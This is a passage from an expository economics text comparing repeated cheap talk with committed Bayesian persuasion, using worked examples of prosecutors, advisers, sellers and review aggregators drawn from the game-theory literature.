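These negative results are consistent with Golosov and colleagues' theorem, in which the state is also fixed and a patient sender reveals it completely. Each type's incentive must hold separately there too, and it can because sender types with squared losses disagree about which sequences of actions are better. In the two-state game, both types want as little l as possible and differ only in how much they mind it, so no pair of sequences can make each type prefer its own.

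As an invented example, suppose the bias is 0.05, the state is either 0.50 or 0.51, and the receiver chooses one early action and then sets the action equal to the reported state for ten periods. Without the early action, the adviser would report 0.51 when the state is 0.50. Now suppose the early action is 0.55 after a report of 0.50 and 0.65 after a report of 0.51.

| Sender's total loss | Reports 0.50 | Reports 0.51 |
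|---|---|---|
| Type 0.50 | 0.0250 | 0.0260 |
| Type 0.51 | 0.0361 | 0.0331 |

Each type now prefers to report truthfully. Both dislike the early action of 0.65, which is above their ideal actions of 0.55 and 0.56. But type 0.51 dislikes it slightly less and also gains more from having the receiver act on 0.51 afterwards. The receiver can therefore use the early action to make the more attractive report worthwhile only for the higher type.

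These numbers cover only the sender. If the first report let the receiver tell the two types apart, the receiver would not choose 0.65, which is why Golosov and colleagues need pools of distant types and the threat of babbling. There is also no similar example for a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state, because every type would assign the same value to any given sequence of actions.

### Why persistence demands more patience

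Renault and colleagues' limit set of equilibrium payoffs, reached as players become more patient, is the same however rarely the state changes. But the rarer the changes, the more patient players must be to get close to it. If the discount factor is held fixed while changes become ever rarer, equilibrium payoffs can converge only to those of the game in which the state never changes.

A calculation that is not in their paper shows how much patience the two-state game requires. Let c = 1.5, and suppose that a shock arrives with probability π after each period, whereupon nature draws a new state, L or R with equal probability. The share of the discounted total that falls before the first shock is

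w = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δπ).

Let x_L and x_R be the parts of this share in which the receiver plays l when the first state is L and R, respectively. Let B_L and B_R be the sender's total payoffs from the periods after the shock in these two cases.

A sender whose first state is L can behave until the first shock as if it were R, and then go on as if the past had been real. (A shock may redraw the same state, which the sender cannot distinguish from no shock, but it can imitate the timing with a private lottery.) For neither type to gain from this deception,

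0.5(x_L − x_R) ≤ B_L − B_R ≤ x_L − x_R.

If the receiver plays l more often when the first state is L, the sender must be compensated after the shock. With a permanent state there is no shock, so the receiver must play l equally often in both states, as before.

The sender gets between 1 and 2 in every period, so B_L − B_R cannot exceed 1 − w, and x_L − x_R is at most 2(1 − w). If the receiver is to follow truthful reports from the start until the first shock, x_L − x_R equals w, which requires w to be at most 2/3. This means that

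δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2π).

With π = 0.4, as in the earlier market example, δ must be at least 0.56. With π = 0.01 it must be at least 0.98, and with π = 0.0001 at least 0.9998. An equilibrium with payoffs close to the limit needs a higher δ than these minimums.

If instead δ stays at 0.99 and π falls to 0.0001, 2(1 − w) is about 0.02. The receiver's actions before the first shock can then depend on the first state for only about 2% of the discounted total, so the game is almost the same as one with a permanent state.

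The receiver is also harder to discipline when the state changes rarely. Once it knows the state, it can act on that knowledge for about 1/π periods before the information goes out of date, and until then the adviser's threat to babble has little effect. That threat can work on a client of ordinary patience if the advice is about a market that turns every few quarters. For a fact that changes once in a generation, the relevant model is much closer to that of Golosov and colleagues.

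## Comparison with a sender who can commit

A sender who can commit makes honesty credible in advance, whereas a patient sender has to do so through the repeated relationship. Either can do better than the other, depending on the players' preferences.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard account of commitment. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict a defendant who is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so the judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whatever the truth. Before learning the truth, the prosecutor designs an investigation by choosing which witnesses to call and which tests to order. The law requires the prosecutor to report the result in full.

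If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge always acquits. If it reveals everything, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability 1/2, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

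### Two ways to find the commitment payoff

One method works with the receiver's beliefs. By Bayes's rule, the beliefs that a disclosure rule produces must average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction, because the sender can produce any distribution of beliefs with that average by choosing a suitable disclosure rule.

Let v(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and acts optimally. For the prosecutor, v is 0 when the probability of guilt is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A rule that leads sometimes to belief 0 and sometimes to belief 1/2 gives the prosecutor a weighted average of v(0) and v(1/2), so the payoff lies on the straight line between those two points on the graph of v. At the prior of 0.3, the line has height 0.6. In general, the sender's payoff with commitment is the value of the *concave envelope* of v at the prior,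 where the concave envelope is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v. If v is concave, the sender gains nothing from disclosure.

The other method works with recommendations. Suppose we replace every message with the name of the action it leads to. Several messages may lead to the same action, but that action was best for the receiver after each of them, so it is still best when the receiver hears only its name. The sender can therefore limit itself to recommendations that the receiver wants to follow. If x(b | s) is the probability of recommending action b in state s, and m(s) is the probability of the state, the rule must satisfy

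Σ m(s) x(b | s) [u²(s, b) − u²(s, b′)] ≥ 0

for every recommended action b and every alternative b′, where the sum runs over the states. This condition is called *obedience*. If the prosecutor recommends convicting the guilty with probability p and the innocent with probability q, obedience requires 0.3p ≥ 0.7q. The prosecutor maximises 0.3p + 0.7q by setting p = 1 and q = 3/7, which again gives 0.6.

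The judge gains nothing from this investigation, because the verdict is right for 70 defendants out of 100, as it would be if the judge acquitted everybody. When the evidence is incriminating, the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge then does what the prosecutor prefers. This assumption is harmless here. The prosecutor could incriminate 42% of innocent defendants instead of 3/7, or 42.9%. The judge would then strictly prefer to convict, and the conviction rate would still be 59.4%. More generally, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that in finite models the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the assumption as long as every action that is ever best for the receiver is the only best action at some belief.

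Commitment is more realistic in some settings than in others. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that American prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused, that leading medical journals accept only trials whose designs were registered in advance, and that schools can adopt coarse grading policies. They also prove that no other form of communication in their setting gives the sender a higher payoff than commitment, and so present the commitment payoff as an upper bound on the gains from communication. In a repeated game, however, the sender can exceed this bound.

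### Three cases

In the cases below, nature draws the state independently in every period, the sender sees the receiver's actions, and the players have a public lottery. The first row uses Kamenica and Gentzkow's figure for commitment. The other comparisons are calculations not found in any of the papers. Each entry is the most the sender can get, and the last column gives the limit as the players become patient.

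| | Single meeting | Commitment | Patient play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor who values all convictions equally | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Prosecutor who gets 2 for convicting the innocent | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Three-state example | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

#### A prosecutor who values all convictions equally

Suppose the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty and can only talk. In a single meeting, the judge always acquits. As with the think tank, every message the prosecutor uses must give the same payoff. After at least one of these messages, the judge thinks guilt is no more than 30% likely and acquits, so the judge must acquit after all of them.

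Now let the two meet over many cases, with a new defendant each time. Let p and q be the probabilities that the judge convicts after truthful reports of guilt and innocence. C1, the condition that no relabelling of the reports pays, holds for every p and q because the prosecutor doesn't care whom the judge convicts. C2 requires the judge to do at least as well as by always acquitting:

0.3p + 0.7(1 − q) ≥ 0.7.

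This simplifies to 0.3p ≥ 0.7q, which is the obedience condition, so the prosecutor's best payoff is again 0.6. Since C1 never holds strictly, Renault and colleagues' first theorem doesn't show that patient players can reach this payoff. Margaria and Smolin's folk theorem for senders of this kind does, so a patient prosecutor can do as well as one who can commit.

#### A prosecutor who prefers to convict the innocent

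Suppose instead that the prosecutor gets 1 for convicting a guilty defendant and 2 for convicting an innocent one, perhaps because winning a weak case does more for a career. With commitment, the best investigation is the same as before. It leads to the conviction of 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants out of 100, so the prosecutor's payoff is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9.

Without commitment, the prosecutor would rather recommend conviction for none of the guilty defendants and six in seven of the innocent ones. The prosecutor would still recommend conviction in 60% of cases, but the payoff would rise to 1.2 per case. A judge who only counted recommendations would not detect the change and would reach the right verdict in just 10% of cases.

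The permutation test, which checks every relabelling of the states, requires

p + 2q ≥ q + 2p,

or q ≥ p. C2 requires q to be at most 3p/7. Only p = q = 0 satisfies both, so the judge never convicts. Because the states are independent, this holds at every discount factor. The prosecutor loses the entire 0.9 by being unable to commit, however long the relationship lasts.

As in the earlier two-state game, a very small preference is enough to cause this. If convicting an innocent defendant is worth 1.01, the commitment payoff is 0.603 and the patient payoff is 0. If it is worth 0.99, both are 0.597. Only the patient payoff drops abruptly when the prosecutor begins to favour convicting the innocent.

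#### A receiver who acts against its own judgement

In the three-state example, both players want L in state s₀, while in s₁ and s₂ each player's preferred action gives the other a payoff of zero. When the states are independent and equally likely, the set of payoffs for patient players is the same triangle as before, and the sender can get a payoff close to 1.

A sender who can commit gets only 2/3. An obedient receiver chooses between M and R as it would in a single meeting, so the sender cannot get more than the receiver, and their payoffs add up to at most 4/3. The sender already gets 2/3 in a single meeting by disclosing only whether the state is s₀, so commitment does not raise its payoff.

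With repetition, the sender can tell the receiver the exact state and still get its favourite action in most periods. Suppose the receiver plays L after s₀. After the other reports, a public lottery selects the sender's favourite action with probability r and the receiver's with probability 1 − r. If r is at least 1/2, the sender has no reason to lie in any period, so the receiver doesn't need quotas or any other check on the reports.

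The receiver does need a reason to comply. It sometimes has to play M when it knows that R would give it 1 and M will give it nothing. If it refuses, the sender babbles from then on and the receiver gets 1/3 per period. When the sender's average payoff is S, the receiver's is 4/3 − S, so it complies if δ(1 − S) ≥ 1 − δ, which means

δ ≥ 1/(2 − S).

For the sender to get a payoff of 5/6, the discount factor must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86. For a payoff of 0.99, it must be at least 0.99. At the sender's highest payoff, the receiver does no better than if it ignored the sender.

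### What repetition enforces and what it relaxes

The cases differ because commitment and repetition put different conditions on the two players.

| Arrangement | Condition on the sender | Condition on the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Single meeting | each type prefers its own message | the action is best after every message |
| Commitment | none | the action is best after every message |
| Patient play, visible actions | C1: no relabelling pays | C2: at least the babbling payoff on average |
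| Patient play, hidden actions | no lie pays that keeps message frequencies fixed | the action is best after almost every message |

A committed sender doesn't need C1, because it cannot change the rule once it knows the state. Without commitment, repetition has to enforce C1, and it fails when the sender would gain from exchanging its reports, as in the second case. But a committed sender must make each recommendation acceptable to the receiver on its own (obedience), whereas a patient sender who sees the receiver's actions only needs to make the relationship as a whole worthwhile for the receiver. Obedience is a stricter condition than C2, and the third case depends on this difference.

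The difference matters only if the receiver has at least three actions. With two, disobeying one recommendation while following the other means taking the same action every time. Both recommendations are then acceptable exactly when following them is at least as good as either constant action, which is C2. So in a game with two actions and independent states, a patient sender can do no better than one who can commit. This explains why the best patient payoff of 1.875 in the earlier game with actions l and r, where state L occurs 75% of the time, is also the commitment payoff. In the think tank example, the lawmaker has three options, and patience with feedback gives up to 7/4 while commitment gives 5/3.

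Kamenica and Gentzkow's upper bound still holds in the setting for which they prove it, where the receiver always takes the best action for its current belief because it has nothing to lose later. In a long relationship, a sender who could commit to an entire plan, including a threat to withhold information from a disobedient receiver, would be constrained only by C2. If the receiver is patient, such a sender could get close to 0.6, 0.9 and 1 in the three cases. Without commitment, patient players fall short of these values only in the second case, where C1 binds.

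The sender in *Paying and Persuading* (2025) has even more tools. It observes a changing state and the receiver's actions, and commits to a whole path of information and payments. The paper is about whether such a sender should ever withhold information to motivate the receiver, given that information is free to produce and the sender could use money instead. The three-state example has no payments, and the threat to withhold information raises the sender's payoff from 2/3 to nearly 1.

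### Committing only to the frequencies

Lin and Liu study a sender who is bound only by how often it sends each message, an assumption between full commitment and none. The receiver's action must still be best for it after each message, so their model combines obedience with a condition like C1. Any outcome that passes their test satisfies both C1 and C2, but the converse does not hold, because a patient receiver may take actions that it would not take after a single recommendation.

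Lin and Liu's credibility condition can also be stated in terms of prices, which shows why the two prosecutors fare so differently. By a theorem from optimal transport, a rule is credible exactly when we could set a price for each message so that a sender who had to pay would choose the message the rule prescribes in every state. Lin and Liu connect this to a 1987 result by Rochet on when payments can induce people to reveal private information. A quota has the same effect as a price because it makes a message scarce.

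At a price of 1 per conviction, the first prosecutor gains nothing from any conviction and is willing to name the right defendants. No price works for the second prosecutor, because it would have to be at most 1 to make convicting the guilty worthwhile and at least 2 to discourage convicting the innocent. The school in Lin and Liu's example gets 2 from placing a strong student and 1 from placing a weak one, so at a price of 1 it still wants to place strong students and is indifferent about weak ones. With 30% strong students, the school's commitment payoff is 0.9, the same as the second prosecutor's. A patient school can get arbitrarily close to 0.9, while the second prosecutor gets nothing even if patient.

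Lin and Liu prove general versions of these two outcomes for ordered states and actions. If the sender's gain from a higher action strictly rises with the state while the receiver's gain never does, no credible rule conveys useful information. If both gains rise with the state and the receiver has only two actions, at least one of the sender's best commitment rules is credible.

In a version of the used-car market where two buyers compete on price, a seller who could commit would reveal the quality of every car and capture all the gains from trade. But no credible rule gives the seller more than the best payoff it could get by disclosing nothing. If one message led buyers to accept better cars than another did, the seller could secretly swap a good car that was about to sell with a slightly worse one that was not, keeping the better car and selling the worse one at the higher price.

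#### When credibility fails because the sender reveals too much

Rising gains on both sides are not always enough when there are more than two actions. Lin and Liu show this with an example in which state H has probability 0.6. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State H | −1, 0 | 0.75, 0.6 | 1, 0.8 | 0, 1 |
| State L | 0, 1 | 0.75, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.6 | −1, 0 |

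The sender wants the moderate actions, a₃ in state H and a₂ in state L. The receiver takes moderate actions only when it is uncertain. If it knew the state, it would take the extreme actions, a₄ in H and a₁ in L. Without information it plays a₃, which gives the sender a payoff of 0.8 and the receiver 0.72.

A committed sender does best with two messages. The first, sent 30% of the time, leads the receiver to believe that H has probability 1/4 and to play a₂. The second, sent the other 70% of the time, leads the receiver to believe that H has probability 3/4 and to play a₃. By calculation, the sender gets 0.8375 and the receiver 0.75. This rule is not credible, because the sender would like to match a₃ more closely with H and a₂ with L, and it can do so without changing how often it sends each message. The messages would then be more informative, and the receiver would switch to a₄ after the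 second. Lin and Liu show that no credible rule gives the sender more than 0.8.

Patient play does better than either arrangement. Suppose the sender reports the state truthfully in every period and the receiver plays a₃ after H and a₂ after L. The sender gets its favourite action each time, so it has no reason to lie. Its average payoff is 0.9, and the receiver's is 0.8. The receiver could gain 0.2 in any period by playing an extreme action, but if the sender then babbled forever, the receiver would lose 0.08 in every later period. It complies if δ is at least 5/7. Both players are better off than under the sender's best commitment rule, because the threat of babbling deters extreme actions, as vague reports do under commitment, while still letting the receiver learn the state.

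#### Who sets the frequencies, and who checks the reports

In Lin and Liu's model, the sender chooses the message frequencies and is bound by them. In a repeated game, the players' equilibrium strategies determine the quota, which affects the sender's payoff. Jain calculates that the think tank gets 3/2 if each reform must make up half of its recommendations, and 5/3 if its preferred reform makes up two thirds.

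An impartial record of frequencies can be more useful than a mediator with much greater powers. Corrao and Dai consider a mediator who takes the sender's side and can commit to any rule for turning the sender's report into a message, but cannot check whether the report is true. They prove that when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, the mediator can reach the commitment payoff only if a single round of cheap talk already does.

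With two states, their condition for an honest report is that the sender's payoff is uncorrelated with the receiver's belief across messages. If the payoff tended to be higher when the receiver thought one state more likely, the sender would always report that state. One of their examples has a seller, three buyers and a platform that acts as the mediator. Two buyers want the product if it suits general users, the third wants it if it suits specialists, and all three buy if they are sufficiently unsure. If the product suits specialists with probability 0.2, their construction implies that the seller sells 2 units on average through direct talk, 2⅓ through the platform and 2.6 with commitment. The platform improves on direct talk by occasionally sending a message that puts off the first two buyers, so that the seller has no reason to overstate the product's appeal to specialists.

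The mediator cannot help the first prosecutor in a single case. The judge convicts only at beliefs above the prior, so conviction and belief are positively correlated unless the judge never convicts. The prosecutor therefore gets 0. Across many cases, the prosecutor gets close to 0.6 without a mediator, because the judge can compare the share of defendants reported guilty with the 30% the judge expects.

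### Committed disclosure when the state changes

If the state changes over time, a sender who can commit must also decide when to disclose it. *Beeps* (Ely, 2017) studies a principal who privately observes a changing state and sends messages to an agent, who acts in each period on current beliefs. In the leading example, the agent works until the probability that an email has arrived rises above a threshold p*, then stops to check. The principal knows when emails arrive and wants the agent to keep working.

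Suppose emails arrive at random, once an hour on average, and p* is 1/2. The following times come from Ely's formulas, without discounting.

| Rule | Average time before the agent checks |
|---|---|
| No beep | 42 minutes |
| Beep as soon as an email arrives | 60 minutes |
| Beep for a random 80% of emails | 70 minutes |
| Beep 42 minutes after the first email arrives | 102 minutes |

The delayed beep is optimal. For the first 42 minutes, the agent learns nothing from silence, and the agent's belief that an email has arrived rises to 1/2. After that, silence means that no email arrived more than 42 minutes ago. The probability that one has arrived since is exactly 1/2, so the agent's belief stays at the threshold and the agent keeps working until the beep.

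The principal must be able to commit to the beep. The beep ends the agent's work, so without commitment the principal would never sound it, and the agent would check after 42 minutes. The agent also cannot use the frequency of the principal's reports to keep the principal honest while waiting for a single email, because the state changes only once.

Ely finds the best rule by extending the concave envelope to many periods. If u(μ) is the principal's current payoff at belief μ and f(μ) is the belief that the agent would hold in the next period without further news, the principal's value function satisfies

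V = cav[(1 − δ)u + δ(V∘f)],

where cav stands for the concave envelope and V∘f is the value at next period's belief. When δ = 0, this is Kamenica and Gentzkow's formula. With δ above zero, the principal also takes into account that information disclosed now affects later beliefs.

If the state can change back, the agent's belief drifts towards the long-run frequency μ* when there is no news. If μ* is at most p*, the principal eventually no longer needs to send messages. If μ* is higher, the principal uses messages that sometimes give false reassurance, so that the agent's belief moves between p* and certainty.

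The market example shows how such a rule works. Suppose an adviser earns 1 whenever the client buys protection against a bad quarter, and the client buys if a bad quarter is at least as likely as a good one. Bad quarters occur 25% of the time. A bad quarter follows another bad one with probability 0.7 and a good one with probability 0.1. The adviser recommends protection in every bad quarter. In a good quarter, the adviser recommends it with probability 2/3 if they recommended it in the previous quarter and 1/9 otherwise. After every recommendation, the client thinks the quarter is bad with probability exactly 1/2, and buys.

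The adviser recommends protection in half of all quarters. The share would be the same if quarters were independent, since the adviser could then recommend it in every bad quarter and a third of the good ones. Persistence only makes the recommendations cluster, so that one follows another 80% of the time. By Jain's bound, a committed adviser cannot average more than this share of half if the client always takes the best current action, and quotas let a patient adviser without commitment get approximately as much.

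With three or more states, the committed sender's problem becomes much harder. Without news, a belief about two states moves steadily towards the long-run frequency, so it can cross the agent's threshold at most once. With more states it may cross repeatedly, and the sender has to choose which way to move the belief as well as when. Ely solves one special case with three states where beliefs never cross back. *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision* (2017), independent work by Renault and colleagues, analyses the problem with many states in more detail.

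## Short-lived receivers, public records and reputation

In the long relationships discussed so far, a receiver could follow advice it disliked because refusing would end the supply of useful advice. A short-lived receiver, one who acts only once, has no later advice to lose and takes the action that looks best at the time. Examples are an investor who reads one report from an analyst and a judge who hears one case from a prosecutor.

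But the sender stays, and later receivers may be able to look up what it said before. If they also learn what the truth was, they can stop believing a sender who lied. So the sender still has a reason to be honest, but each receiver will only do what it judges best.

### Why randomising does not pay

A committed sender often randomises. With commitment, the prosecutor who values all convictions equally gets 0.6 by incriminating every guilty defendant and a random three in seven of the innocent ones. If later judges see past recommendations and learn that an innocent defendant was convicted, they can't tell whether the prosecutor followed the random rule or lied on purpose.

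Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, work out how much a long-lived player loses from this problem in general. In their example, the player chooses U or D while a new opponent responds in each period. The player's favourite response gives it 4 with U and 2 with D, but the opponent chooses that response only if D has a probability of at least 1/2. If later opponents could check the probabilities, the player would choose U and D equally often and average 3. If they see only the chosen actions, the player averages at most 2, however patient it is.

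To see why, let v be the player's highest equilibrium payoff. To get the favourite response in the first period, the player must randomise, so it must be willing to choose D. That pays at most 2 now and at most v afterwards, so

v ≤ (1 − δ) × 2 + δv,

which means that v ≤ 2. The other responses pay even less. In general, a player who has to randomise earns no more than it would get from the worst of the actions it uses. Choosing a better action must lead to a punishment that cancels the gain, and since the player really does choose that action some of the time, the punishment really happens.

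We can calculate the bound for the prosecutor. The committed prosecutor in effect mixes two plans, reporting honestly with probability 4/7 and recommending conviction whatever the truth with probability 3/7. If judges believe the recommendations, the prosecutor's payoff is 0.3 under the honest plan and 1 under the other. The bound is the lower of these, 0.3, which is half the commitment payoff. No other mixture does better. To gain anything from innocent defendants once punishments are counted, the prosecutor would need the judge to be willing to convict after every message sent about them, which is impossible when only 30% of defendants are guilty.

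The prosecutor can average 0.3 convictions per case by always being honest, if judges never again believe a prosecutor who has lied. A lie gains one conviction but loses an average of 0.3 convictions in each later case, so honesty requires a discount factor of at least 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

The prosecutor can also lie some of the time and end up with the same average conviction rate. Suppose it follows the commitment rule, and judges ignore it for a while after each wrongful conviction. The punishment must make the prosecutor lose one conviction on average, and it loses 0.3 of a conviction per ignored case, so for a very patient prosecutor the punishment lasts about three and a third cases. Wrongful convictions occur in 30% of trusted cases, so there is on average one ignored case for every trusted one. The prosecutor wins 60% of the trusted cases, or 30% of all cases. Judges reach the right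 verdict only 70% of the time, whereas they would always do so if the prosecutor were honest.

If one patient judge heard every case, the same prosecutor could average close to 0.6, because the judge could make up for a run of acquittals by convicting for a while without useful advice. A judge who hears only one case would never do this, so the only possible adjustment is to ignore the prosecutor, which lowers the average.

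The loss disappears if the long-lived player weights all periods equally instead of discounting. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin prove that the player can then do as well as if opponents could see the probabilities, because nothing that happens in a finite number of periods affects a long-run average. With discounting, the loss remains at any discount factor below one, however close.

### What a public record supports

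*Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) applies this logic to advice. A sender who cares only about the receivers' actions talks to a new receiver in each period, and the state is independent across periods. Suppose receivers see all past messages and states. Each disclosure rule can then be scored by finding the lowest payoff the sender gets from any message it uses in each state, and averaging these payoffs over the states. The sender's best payoff is the highest score among all disclosure rules.

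Apart from knife-edge cases, the sender can therefore achieve the commitment payoff only if the best rule sends a single message in each state. Such a rule may use the same message for several states, but it never randomises, so any departure from it shows up in the record at once and honest senders are never punished.

Best and Quigley's model does not cover the adviser with a constant bias, because this adviser's payoff depends on the state, but the reasoning carries over. With commitment, the adviser would choose complete honesty, which needs no randomising. Suppose the best share of stocks is uniform and independent across clients, and each client can see the earlier advice and the shares that turned out to be best. A lie gains the adviser at most b², but the babbling that follows lowers the adviser's expected payoff by 1/12 in every later period. With a bias of 0.08, a discount factor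 of 0.08 is enough to keep the adviser honest.

Records are often inaccurate, and this hurts honest senders too. Best and Quigley's example is an online seller whose products are good one third of the time. Customers buy only if a product is at least as likely to be good as bad, and each buyer leaves a review that is correct with probability p. To deter lies, a bad review must cost the seller 1/p sales. But a good product gets a bad review with probability 1 − p, so the seller averages

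(1/3) × [1 − (1 − p)/p].

The seller's payoff is 1/3 if reviews are always right, 0.30 if they are right 90% of the time and 0.11 if they are right 60% of the time. With commitment, the seller would get 2/3.

Waiting for many reviews before punishing does not help if customers see the whole record. At some points, one more bad review would make no difference to the seller, who would then certainly lie. Customers could work out when this was the case and would not buy.

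### When advice and its use both stay private

At the other extreme, nobody finds out afterwards whether the advice was right. In Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), *Goodwill in communication*, an expert advises the same decision maker over time, but the quality of the advice and the extent to which the decision maker follows it both stay private. Because only the messages can affect future play, the decision maker takes the action that is best for the current period, as in Jain's game without feedback, and so behaves like a short-lived receiver.

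Kuvalekar and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to cheap talk in which the expert can also burn money, up to a cap. Burning money means publicly giving up some payoff while sending a message. In the repeated game, the expert gives up future payoff, because certain messages make the relationship less valuable to the expert. The loss is capped because it can't exceed what the future relationship is worth. The equivalence holds at any discount factor, not just as it approaches one.

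Burning money helps only if the expert values the same response differently in different states. One example is Lin and Liu's school, which gets 2 from placing a strong student and 1 from placing a weak one. (The calculation is not from either paper.) In a single meeting, the school would recommend everybody and employers would hire nobody. But if each recommendation lowers the present value of the school's later payoffs by 1, the effect is the same as the price of 1 per recommendation in the previous section, and the school can be honest. If 30% of students are strong, its average payoff is 0.3. At a discount factor of 0.95, the players could produce this loss with a public lottery that has an 18% chance of ending all useful communication after each recommendation.

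The prosecutor who values all convictions equally gains nothing from this, because such a loss would also cancel its gain from convicting the guilty.

### Two ways to restore the commitment payoff

A fuller record would let the sender randomise without being punished. Best and Quigley suggest a device they call a coin and cup. Before each report, the sender shakes a coin in a cup and looks at it. The receiver sees the cup but not the coin, and everyone sees the coin after the receiver has acted.

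The prosecutor would need a random number between 0 and 1 instead of a coin. The prosecutor could then promise to accuse an innocent defendant only when the number is below 3/7. The current judge can't see the number, so an accusation is just convincing enough for the judge to convict. Later judges know both the number and the truth, so they can check whether the prosecutor followed the rule. They punish only violations, which never happen, so the prosecutor gets 0.6.

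The table shows the highest payoff a patient sender can get as receivers see more, calculated from the results above for the two prosecutors in the previous section and the school. The last column equals the commitment payoff.

| | Single meeting | Only past messages visible | Past states visible too | Random draws visible too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor who values all convictions equally | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
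| Prosecutor who gets 2 for convicting the innocent | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| School | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

In *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, Pei (2020) objects that the sender would not want to reveal the draw truthfully. A prosecutor who accused an innocent defendant when the number was 0.9 would want to report 0.1. The device therefore works only if the sender can't tamper with the draw. Best and Quigley mention time-locked safes and blockchain records as ways to ensure this.

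Their other solution is to show receivers less information. A review aggregator gives the online seller a rating of "good" or "bad". A good rating lasts for a long block of sales, after which the aggregator compares the seller's claims with the reviews. A seller who fails this test gets a bad rating for a fixed time, during which customers ignore the seller's claims. Customers see only the current rating, not the earlier reviews or how soon the next test will come.

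The seller knows when the test is due, and will sometimes lie for certain because it can get more bad reviews without failing. A customer who knew the seller was in that position would not buy, but one who can't tell one moment in the block from another has to judge the claim by the seller's average behaviour, which the test constrains. Honest sellers rarely fail, because mistaken reviews average out over a long block. Best and Quigley prove that the seller's average payoff can come arbitrarily close to the commitment payoff even when individual reviews are inaccurate. In the published version (2024), they conclude that coarse summary statistics can support, without loss, any communication that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk.

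The aggregator must itself commit to a way of summarising reviews, although it could publish the full record after each block so that people can check. It also chooses how strict the test is. Customers gain nothing from trading under the seller's best rule, but would gain 1/3 per period from an honest seller. Best and Quigley calculate that a platform that earns a share of sellers' profits will favour sellers unless customers are quick to leave. Customers are likely to lose from the change to summary ratings if reviews are nearly always right, but both sides are likely to gain if reviews are very noisy.

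Best and Quigley relate their model to a 2002 rule that made American brokerages publish the distribution of their recommendations. They cite research showing that the share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 51% almost immediately and to 42% by the following year, and that prices responded more strongly to the remaining "buy" recommendations. This fits the model but is weak evidence for its mechanism, because brokerages that merely wanted to avoid looking too optimistic would also have issued fewer "buy" recommendations.

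### A reputation for following a rule

The bound of 0.3 assumes that judges are sure the prosecutor acts only in self-interest. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, drop this assumption. Their receivers think there is some chance that the sender is a *behavioural type*, which always follows a fixed rule. Here, the behavioural type accuses every guilty defendant and a fixed share q of the innocent ones, with q below 3/7 so that judges who recognised the type would believe its accusations. Judges see all past recommendations and learn who was guilty. The prosecutor's reputation is the probability they assign to the behavioural type.

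A patient enough prosecutor then gets a payoff of at least about 0.3 + 0.7q in every equilibrium, even if its initial reputation is very low. This is 0.44 when q is 0.2 and 0.594 when q is 0.42. The result follows from a 1992 theorem by Fudenberg and Levine. If the prosecutor copies the behavioural type for long enough, judges come to expect that type's behaviour, and a patient prosecutor loses little while they learn.

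Reputation avoids the earlier bound because the prosecutor's later payoffs can now rise as well as fall. When judges know the prosecutor's type, honesty can never lead to a better position than the best equilibrium the players started with, so only a loss after lying can make the prosecutor indifferent. With reputation, clearing an innocent defendant raises the prosecutor's standing and later payoffs, and accusing one lowers them, so the prosecutor can be indifferent between the two without a loss on average.

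Mathevet and colleagues use computation and proofs to describe the sender's best equilibrium. At very high reputations, the prosecutor accuses every innocent defendant and judges still believe it. At middling reputations, it randomises, and changes in its reputation are enough to keep it indifferent. At low reputations, keeping it indifferent also requires inefficient punishments of the kind described earlier. As the prosecutor becomes more patient, the share of innocent defendants it accuses approaches 3/7 at almost every reputation, even if the behavioural type accuses far fewer. This limit assumes that a patient prosecutor lies more when its reputation is higher, which held in nearly all of their computations.

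Mathevet and colleagues show that, at any fixed discount factor, a behavioural type too close to the ideal rule does not help unless the prosecutor's reputation is already extremely high. Suppose the reputation is 0.5. If the behavioural type accuses 20% of innocent defendants, judges will still convict as long as the ordinary prosecutor accuses no more than 66% of them. At that rate, clearing an innocent defendant raises the reputation to 0.70. If the behavioural type instead accuses 42%, the ordinary prosecutor can accuse only 44%. The two then behave so similarly that clearing a defendant raises the reputation only to 0.51, which is too little to make up for the lost conviction.

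The ordinary prosecutor also loses its reputation eventually, because it lies more often than the behavioural type and judges work out which one they face. The players then return to the game without reputation. This takes so long that the loss of reputation hardly affects a patient prosecutor's total payoff.

#### Senders who dislike lying

Pei replaces the rule-bound type with senders who all choose what is best for them but differ in how much they dislike lying. Each type loses a fixed amount c whenever its message is false, and only the sender knows c. Receivers are short-lived and see past states and messages. If a conviction is worth 1 and every possible c is below 1, every type would lie to a judge who believed its messages.

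Let c₁ be the highest cost that judges consider possible. Pei proves that the highest payoff a patient sender with cost c can get is

p × [1 + (c₁ − c)/(2p + c₁(1 − 2p))],

where p is the probability of the state in which receivers want the high action, here 0.3. For a prosecutor who doesn't mind lying at all, the formula gives 0.49 when c₁ is 0.5 and 0.58 when it is 0.9. As c₁ approaches 1, the payoff approaches the commitment payoff of 0.6. It doesn't matter how unlikely the type with cost c₁ is.

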